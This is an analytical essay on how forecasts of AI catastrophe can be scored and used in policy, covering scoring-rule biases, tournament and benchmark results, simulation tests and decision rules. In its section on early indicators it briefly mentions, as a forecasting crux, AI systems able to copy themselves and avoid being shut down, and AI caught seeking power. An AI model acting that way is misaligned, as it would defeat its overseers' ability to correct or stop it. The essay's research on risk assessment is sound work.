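People rarely check forecasts of disaster until a disaster happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) shows that if people check only then, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy.

A proper scoring rule stops being proper when someone applies it only to the cases that turned out badly. For example, one of 100 independent dangers causes a disaster in a year when each had a 1% chance of doing so. A careful forecaster had given each danger a 1% chance, and an alarmist had given each 50%. On the disaster alone, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.25 and the careful forecaster's is 0.98, where lower is better. Over all 100 dangers, the alarmist still gets 0.25, but the careful forecaster gets 0.0099. Scoring only the dangers that caused no disaster also makes the rule improper, because forecasters then do best by saying that nothing will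 ever happen.

Splitting the cases by outcome and grading both groups doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 900 dangers a 1% chance and 100 dangers a 10% chance. About 19 disasters follow, nine from the 1% dangers and ten from the 10% dangers. The average forecast for those 19 was only 5.7%, so the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated them. The average for the other 981 was 1.8%, which looks too high for dangers that never happened. To judge calibration fairly, an analyst has to group the cases by the probability the forecaster gave beforehand.

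Mulargia et al. (2017) point out that Japan's national hazard map seriously understated the risk in the area where the 2011 Tohoku earthquake struck, and they list other cases. The map may have been wrong, but even a perfect map would show low risk in many places, and large earthquakes would occasionally hit some of them. To find out whether this happened too often for the maps to be right, an analyst would also have to count the places rated low-risk that had no large earthquake.

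### Events that may come at any time

Most forecasting questions about AI disasters ask whether one will happen before a deadline. If it does, the forecasters can be scored at once, but if it doesn't, they have to wait. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, proved that because of this delay, a proper scoring rule is no longer proper for forecasters who prefer rewards sooner. They value the score they would get after an early disaster more than the one they would get after a late disaster or none, so they do best to exaggerate the probability of a disaster.

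In their simplest case, with only two possible dates and the Brier score, the best report is

(p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

where p is the forecaster's real probability, e is the part of it that falls on the earlier date, and r is how much more the forecaster values the earlier reward. Someone who believes in a 5% chance, half of it early, and values the earlier reward twice as much (r = 1) should report 7.3%.

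Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points for accuracy. They compared 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained after the researchers balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question.

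Impatience may not be the whole explanation. Forecasters should keep lowering the probability as a deadline approaches and nothing happens, and people who forget would produce the same gap. Either way, forecasts of AI disasters could be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The Metaculus figures don't show how large the effect would be for a forecast of 1%, or for an expert who answers a survey and is never scored.

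Deadlines that haven't passed also limit which forecasts can be scored today. A question about whether an AI disaster will happen by 2050 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until 2050. An analyst who graded such questions in 2035 could score only those where a disaster had happened, which would recreate the forecaster's dilemma. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this by leaving out questions whose outcome might still have been unknown when they collected their data. The same rule would prevent anyone from scoring the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 for decades.

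## Substitutes for outcomes that have not happened

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of AI catastrophe, so they test forecasters on questions that can be scored sooner. These include ordinary short-range questions and questions about events in simulated worlds, early signs of danger, and how other forecasters will answer. Good scores on these questions are useful only if they are evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe.

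### Short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

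| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. They probably weren't independent, because faster progress in language models could explain all four results. The weight of the evidence may be closer to that of a single question.

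The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was again further off.

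Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, though it still didn't beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their accuracy here is weak evidence that they would forecast catastrophes well, because an algorithm that assumes no change will be accurate until a catastrophe happens.

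The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Short-range skill could still be relevant, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 could be missed by chance, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, which pushes any correlation towards zero. But neither sceptics nor worried experts can use the tournament to argue that the best forecasters agree with them.

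AI progress has exceeded many more forecasts since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

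Todd also predicted that the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 94% by September 2026. One explanation Todd gives is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or fall back to the older one, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between them. In any forecast, a midpoint can be a sensible average of two possibilities and still be wrong whichever one comes true.

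Other collections of forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were also fairly close, although the median for Cybench, the set of hacking problems, was 20 points too low. Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI advances extremely quickly. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%.

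The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to raise their forecasts of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. When they were asked in the survey after the tournament to assume very advanced AI by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose to only 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. Correcting their views on the speed of AI progress would therefore leave most of their disagreement with the experts unresolved.

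Progress on benchmarks is also weak evidence about the later steps to a catastrophe. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though they underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Similarly, a forecaster could misjudge how soon AI will be able to help make a weapon and still be right that society will cope.

Good average accuracy also does not guarantee accuracy where it matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

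### AI models that match superforecasters

The case for trusting AI models' forecasts of catastrophe also relies on short-range questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, its dashboard of AI models' catastrophe forecasts, it cited the models' results on ForecastBench, a benchmark it also runs. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

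The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The p-value for the best system, made by Cassi AI, was 0.41, which doesn't rule out a difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

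The comparison uses forecasts that 39 superforecasters made once, in July 2024, and adjusts statistically for the different questions newer AI systems answered. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, but here they worked largely alone. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

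A more recent comparison suggests that the parity is real for ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points.

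It is less clear how much of the AI systems' success comes from their own forecasting. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this baseline. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

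When the institute's own baseline models weren't given the price, they scored 51.5 on ForecastBench's index, barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. When they were given the price, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying it.

No market has a well-tested price for AI catastrophe. The closest substitutes are surveys of experts and superforecasters, which AIRO's models can find when they search the web. Copying market prices works on ForecastBench because those prices have a good record on its questions. Surveys about catastrophe have no such record, so a model that copied one would repeat any mistake in it.

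ForecastBench also gives little information about rare events. Its index is based on the Brier score, which barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. A model could match superforecasters on the index and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of every very unlikely event.

### Simulated worlds

In the real world, a rare event either happens or doesn't, and nobody learns what its probability was. In a simulation, researchers can estimate the probability by running the same situation many times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, did this with Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities develop without a mayor, paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, and ran each of the 30 snapshots forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 12 of the 1,000 replays, the true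 probability of a crash was about 1.2%.

Twenty-four AI models received a written report on each city and its disaster history. They answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each snapshot at four dates, from three to ten game years ahead, for a total of 3,000 questions. Of these, 940 were tail questions with a true probability above zero and at most 5%.

The average true probability of the tail questions was 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated on average. None did better than a forecaster who answered 5% every time. The more capable models overestimated less.

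Lee and colleagues scored the tail questions by how much worse a forecast was than the true probability q. For a forecast f, the expected loss in bits is

q × log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f))

If q is 1.5%, the penalty is 0.025 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.42 bits for a forecast of 30%, about 17 times as large. The penalty for a forecast of 0.1% is 0.039 bits, so a forecast that is 15 times too low scores worse than one that is about three times too high.

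AI models appear to exaggerate rare dangers in these results partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose a forecaster can't tell from the reports which of two equally common kinds of event a question is about. One kind has a true chance of 1% and the other 19%, so the right forecast for both is 10%. If researchers keep only the questions with a true chance of 5% or less, the forecasts will look ten times too high, even though they are perfectly calibrated over all the questions.

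The published figures show how large this effect could be. The average true probability across all 3,000 questions must have been between 10% and 40%. A forecaster who knew that average, but not which events were rare, could give it as every answer and be calibrated overall. Their answers to the tail questions would still look about 7 to 27 times too high. The models' average forecasts on those questions were 3 to 20 times too high.

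The constant 5% forecast has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing that every question in the set is at or below 5%. The base rate, meaning how often the same kind of event happened in the other cities, is a better comparison because it doesn't use that knowledge. Of the 24 models, 16 beat the base rate, so most models' forecasts benefited from the reports, but the other eight would have done better with the base rate alone.

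Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a second game, FreeCiv, in which five civilisations compete. On its tail questions, the models' average forecasts were again far too high, at 13% to 34% for events with an average probability of 2%. But on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, every model's forecasts were too low on average. The forecasts hardly followed the true probabilities, which explains both errors.

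Some of the error was unavoidable, because the replays started from the complete game state and the AI models saw only a summary. But the AI models didn't make full use of the information they had. In a third test, about an epidemic, a textbook model that used only the written report beat 17 of the 24 AI models.

Their forecasts of quantities were instead too low. The true value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile only a quarter of the time. It did so 56% of the time in FreeCiv when forecasting 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time with historical records of measles in American states when forecasting 20 weeks ahead. An AI model might therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster when asked about it directly, but underestimate it when the chance is calculated from the model's forecast of how many people AI might harm. Risk models like SaferAI's use both kinds of estimate, so the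 two errors could partly cancel or hide each other.

### What the simulations mean for AIRO

AIRO gives a 6% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and it would be a mistake to divide that by a number between 3 and 20. Lee and colleagues asked up to 50 questions in one prompt and mostly used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, whereas AIRO's models can search the web and give some very low probabilities, such as 0.01% for the next 12 months.

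The simulations undermine the inference that a model at parity on ForecastBench can be trusted to forecast rare events. Models' rankings on the simulated questions correlated only weakly with their rankings on ForecastBench (0.37), although they agreed closely with those on two other forecasting benchmarks. A model's rank on ForecastBench may therefore not show how well it would do on the simulated questions, and neither set of questions is about catastrophe.

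Simulations could test much smaller probabilities than they have so far. An event with a true chance of 0.01% has a 90% chance of never happening in 1,000 replays, and Lee and colleagues left out events that never happened. But a replay of ten game years in Micropolis takes about a tenth of a second, so one processor core could run a million replays in about 31 hours. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes that human forecasters also use simulated worlds, to practise judging probabilities below 1% and learn to recognise systems that can slip out of control quickly.

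Programmers wrote the disasters in Micropolis and its rules are fixed, so the main uncertainty is about the city's exact state and the random numbers. Forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about the rules themselves. A simulation can usefully show that someone is bad at handling small probabilities, but even a perfect score can't show that they have the right model of the real world.

### Early indicators

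Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the long run. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics and worried experts searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would lead them to revise their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions resolve in 2030.

To measure how useful a question is, researchers ask for the probability of the event and for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the current estimate:

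0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So nobody can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average. But if two people disagree about what will happen, we can still expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink, because one of them will be more surprised than the other.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than a theoretical argument. The worried participants said they would be reassured if years passed without one. Yet for the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

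The 5% figure looks discouraging partly because it measures the gap in percentage points. A sceptic who moved from 0.12% to 3% would raise their estimate 25-fold, enough to change many decisions, but would close only about 14% of the gap with someone at 20%. The ratio between the two forecasts would fall from 167 to less than seven.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants' strongest cruxes were about research on making AI do what its makers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group, which is another reason to doubt that the forecasts Todd scored can settle the argument about catastrophe. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

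By 2030, it should be clearer whose short-range forecasts were better, but the two groups could easily still disagree about the long range. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. A sceptic who was wrong about 2030 could accept that progress is faster than they expected and still expect humans to be in charge in 2100.

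A *conditional forecast* states in advance how much the risk would change if an indicator appeared. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for forecasts of biological risk that depended on whether AI models reached a threshold of ability. This is useful because a test can show that a model has reached the threshold long before anyone uses it to cause an epidemic.

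Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic at 0.2% if AI models stay below the threshold and 1% if they cross it. If the panel gives a 10% chance of crossing it this year, its overall forecast is 0.28%. When a model crosses the threshold, the forecast should jump to 1%. If a panel had thought this unlikely, the test would reveal its mistake about AI progress. But the test wouldn't show whether 1% was right. Checking that would require epidemics, or a very long time without any, because a single year without one is about 99% likely at either rate.

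AIRO also makes conditional forecasts, and one of them can soon be given a limited test. In September 2026, its models predicted the highest score that any AI model would have in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The group's probability rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the actual score in March is that high, researchers can check whether the models raise their forecasts as much as they predicted. A match would be useful evidence that the models are consistent, but it wouldn't show that their catastrophe forecasts are accurate.

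Tests in simulated worlds suggest that models may struggle to judge how much to revise a forecast after learning something new. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues told models about a later event, such as the start of a war, and asked for a new forecast. When the news mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

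### Forecasting other people's forecasts

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe *reciprocal scoring*, a way to score forecasters without waiting for the event. The organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and scores each team on how well it predicts the median of the other team's answers. A team asked about extinction by 2100 can get its score within days.

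If the other team is careful and well informed, a team can best predict its answer by working out what a careful and well-informed person would conclude. When both teams do this, neither can improve its expected score by doing something else, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium.

But other equilibria exist. If both teams answer 1% to every question, both get perfect scores, whatever the real risks are. Putting forecasters in separate teams makes it harder for them to arrange this, and choosing forecasters who care about the right answer gives them a reason not to. But teams that know the same published number can coordinate on it without communicating. Anyone asked to guess a panel's median for AI extinction could start from the tournament's 0.38% for superforecasters. Two copies of the same AI model would also predict each other's answers very well, even with no information about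 the risk.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize a forecaster for knowing more than the others. Suppose someone has seen strong evidence that the risk is 20%, but expects the other team, which hasn't seen it, to answer 1%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the other team's median, they would expect a penalty of 0.036 for answering 20% and none for answering 1%. This is especially harmful when forecasting AI catastrophe, where the most valuable contribution might be a danger that only one person has thought of.

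Karger and colleagues accept that predicting opinions is a weaker standard than predicting events. They propose trusting the method only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things that can be checked. They also recommend "shadowing", in which forecasters give both their own probability and their prediction of the other team's. Earlier work found that people who forecast events well also tended to predict other forecasters' answers well, at least in the short run. It is unknown whether this holds for events decades away, because nobody can yet learn from the outcomes which answers good forecasters give.

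Similar methods look for skilled forecasters instead of good forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways of finding them when questions take years to resolve. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* proposes scoring people by how closely their forecasts match their peers', and reports that this can identify talented forecasters before any event has resolved. The method works when the group is roughly right and individuals err in different directions. If the whole group shares a mistake, the method gives the highest scores to the people who share it most closely. In the 2022 tournament, a participant who correctly expected AI to win Olympiad gold by 2025 would have looked like an outlier.

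Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid progress) in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described a third question, about the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the three questions can have different correct answers, even for someone whose beliefs stay the same.

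Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of panelists choosing it is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. An expert who had the same expectations about the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

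Nobody knows how many panelists made calculations like these. At least one, a superforecaster, later admitted to answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. If others did the same, the 23% combines answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a question about what the panel will say is easier to score. It also argued that a panel's collective view is more trustworthy than any one expert's, and that the error did not affect the report's main findings. These are fair points, but each answer combines an expert's opinion of AI with the expert's opinion of the panel, and a reader can't separate the two from a single number.

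titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking what the panel will choose. The direct question might never have an undisputed answer, but readers would at least know what the experts believed.

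## Using the forecasts in decisions

A government that turns down a $1 billion safeguard against a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the safeguard would lower the chance of that disaster by less than one percentage point, even if it never wrote that figure down. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't try to estimate such figures for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the published probabilities are guesses, and that guesses that look precise mislead policymakers.

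### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons, and a probability alone isn't a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

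One is induction from past cases. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which records are used, which is good enough for an insurer. But no past case resembles human extinction caused by AI, and the reference classes compared earlier put the yearly chance of extinction anywhere from below one in 870,000 to one in six. The objection is weaker for smaller disasters such as cyberattacks, for which insurers have records, though imperfect ones.

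Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers, for example, can work out how often large asteroids should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have seen. For a loss of control over AI, nobody seems to have a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. But theories vary in how well they support a forecast. Reactor engineers had good physics, yet reactor cores worldwide melted about five times as often as the engineers had estimated for American reactors.

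That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Forecasters could cite their track records instead of their reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tail risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1%. They calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

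Those figures depend heavily on the test used. The two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the bad habit affects only one answer in a hundred. If both answered the same questions, about 110,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,100 if every question also had a true chance below 1%. Someone who says 1% for dangers whose real chance is one in a million would be behind an accurate forecaster by 20 to 1 after about 300 questions, simply because nothing happened. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 300 independent, resolved questions that resemble AI extinction, which is the reference-class problem again.

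Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty when an event forecast at zero probability happens. This last point is weaker because, as one of their footnotes explains, the best report is the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the median, but it is the predictive probability, which is the number to use in a decision.

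They leave out the reasons forecasts might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts. That preference is harder to defend now, because since they wrote, the experts have done better than the superforecasters on the tournament's four resolved questions about AI.

### Implicit probabilities

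Defenders of forecasting reply that decisions about AI rest on probabilities anyway. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" has made a vague estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower, and they conclude that people should stop pretending to quantify the risk. But the disagreement is visible only because Khan gave a number instead of just saying "low".

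Probabilities can also contradict one another, which is easier to notice when they are stated as numbers than in words. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a national blackout caused by AI at 1%, and would raise the first figure to one in a thousand after such a blackout. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk puts the chance of extinction at ten in a million or more.

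The same scrutiny applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this is also a judgment about the probability of extinction, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. A commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

None of this fully answers the point about legitimacy. An official whose numbers are consistent still can't show that they are correct, and a company that loses money because of them may reasonably want more justification. However, leaving AI alone also exposes people to a danger because of a contested belief. The demand for public justification is a good reason to publish the evidence behind a forecast, but it doesn't obviously favour inaction.

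In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) raises a different objection, which is that people make predictions not only to help someone decide but also for small talk, attention and reputation. A court astrologer whom Louis XI of France was planning to execute, for example, saved himself by predicting that the king would die three days after him. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, a government can't work out from a 2% chance of catastrophe whether to spend its money on vaccines or power grids. Risk models and conditional forecasts can help with that choice, so the objection is a better argument against quoting headline figures than against forecasting.

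Headline figures also hide the effect of precautions, as a second commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Deciding on a precaution therefore requires two forecasts, one with it and one without it. The commenter doubted that the forecast "without" means anything for AI, since companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. This is a real problem when forecasting AI with no safety work at all, but less of a problem for a specific measure, such as compulsory outside testing before release.

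### When ignorance changes the choice

Forecasters A and B both gave an AI system a 2% chance of a serious accident next month. A relied on a known rate, and B on a 10% chance of a flaw that would make the chance of an accident 20%. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and someone has to decide now, once and for all, whether to pay for a safeguard that would prevent it. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, under either forecast, so B's ignorance about the flaw makes no difference to a decision maker who wants the lowest average loss.

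It starts to matter when the decision maker can find something out first. Suppose the safeguard costs $5 million. At a 2% risk it isn't worth buying. But a study could show whether the system has the flaw, and if it does, spending $5 million would avoid an expected loss of $20 million. With the study, the decision maker pays $5 million in one case out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.5 million. The value of the study is the difference between the two averages:

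$2 million − 0.1 × $5 million = $1.5 million

Anyone who can get the study for less should do so before deciding. The study is worth nothing to Forecaster A, because A does not expect its results to be surprising. Its value also depends on the price of the safeguard.

| Price of the safeguard | Best choice without the study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Buy | $0.9 million |
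| $2 million | Either | $1.8 million |
| $5 million | Don't buy | $1.5 million |
| $19 million | Don't buy | $0.1 million |
| $25 million | Don't buy | Nothing |

Information is worth most to a decision maker who is evenly torn between the options. Even a fairly informative test is useless if no result would change the decision. Suppose the study always detects the flaw but also raises a false alarm for half of all safe systems. An alarm would then raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 18%, and the forecast from 2% to 3.6%. The expected loss of $3.6 million would still be below the $5 million price, so the decision maker would do the same thing whatever the result.

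A forecaster can also learn by waiting. Suppose the system will run for ten months and a $15 million safeguard would cover all of them. Both forecasters expect an average of $20 million in damage without the safeguard, so both would rather buy it today than never. But B would do better to run the system unprotected and buy the safeguard only if a first accident proves that the flaw exists, which would cost about $10 million on average. A would learn nothing from an accident, so A should buy the safeguard at once.

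B's plan works only if people survive the first accident and can still act on it. If the first accident is the catastrophe, they would learn too late by waiting, so they need evidence from elsewhere. Ignorance is also a reason to prefer reversible steps. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't take back the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) after publishing them.

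Ignorance matters to insurers even when they can't reduce it. An insurer that covers 1,000 copies of the system for a month expects 20 claims on either view. If A is right and the copies fail independently, it needs money for 31 claims to have a 99% chance of paying them all. If B is right, either every copy has the flaw or none does, and the insurer needs money for 216 claims to have the same chance.

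### Rules that do without a single probability

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on a choice. In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Monitoring costs $1 billion and halves the chance of the disaster, while strict limits on AI cost $25 billion and cut the chance by 90%. The table gives each option's expected cost in billions of dollars, including the price of the measure.

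| Option | If the chance is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Monitoring | 1.05 | 6 | 51 |
| Strict limits | 25 | 26 | 35 |

Monitoring has the lowest expected cost for every probability between 0.2% and 6%. Two officials who put the probability at 0.3% and 5% would therefore both choose monitoring, although one estimate is about 17 times the other. The medians from the 2023 study fall outside that range, at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group, so at these costs the sceptics would do nothing and the worried group would want strict limits.

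A *worst-case rule* chooses the option that does best if the highest plausible risk is the true one. Here that option is strict limits, at $35 billion. The lower-risk columns don't affect the choice, so one respected pessimist can determine the policy.

*Minimax regret* is less extreme. For each risk level, it measures how much worse an option is than the best one available, and then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is $16 billion for monitoring (at 10% risk), about $25 billion for strict limits (at 0.01%) and $65 billion for doing nothing, so the rule selects monitoring. This choice also depends on the upper end of the range. If it were 13% instead of 10%, the rule would select strict limits.

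*Robust satisficing* means setting a cap on acceptable cost and choosing the option that stays within it over the widest range of risks. With a cap of $15 billion, the choice is monitoring, which stays within the cap up to a risk of 2.8%. Doing nothing does so only up to 1.5%, and strict limits exceed the cap at any risk. With a cap of $40 billion, the choice is strict limits, which stay within the cap up to a risk of 15%, compared with 7.8% for monitoring. People then have to agree on the cap instead of the probability, which may be easier because the cap depends on what they are willing to lose.

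Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible. At a risk of 0.01%, monitoring costs almost a billion dollars more than doing nothing, so it would fail the second condition unless it had other benefits, such as catching ordinary fraud. This condition is in effect the opposite of the worst-case rule, because it lets the most optimistic estimate rule out a policy.

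Very small probabilities cause trouble for all of these rules. If "worst case" covers anything that could conceivably happen, strict limits also have a terrible worst case, since they might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. The worst-case rule therefore needs a cut-off for what counts as plausible, and choosing one requires the kind of probability judgment the rule was meant to avoid. With satisficing, an option can look robust across a range of probabilities that excludes the true one, because no available record can show whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

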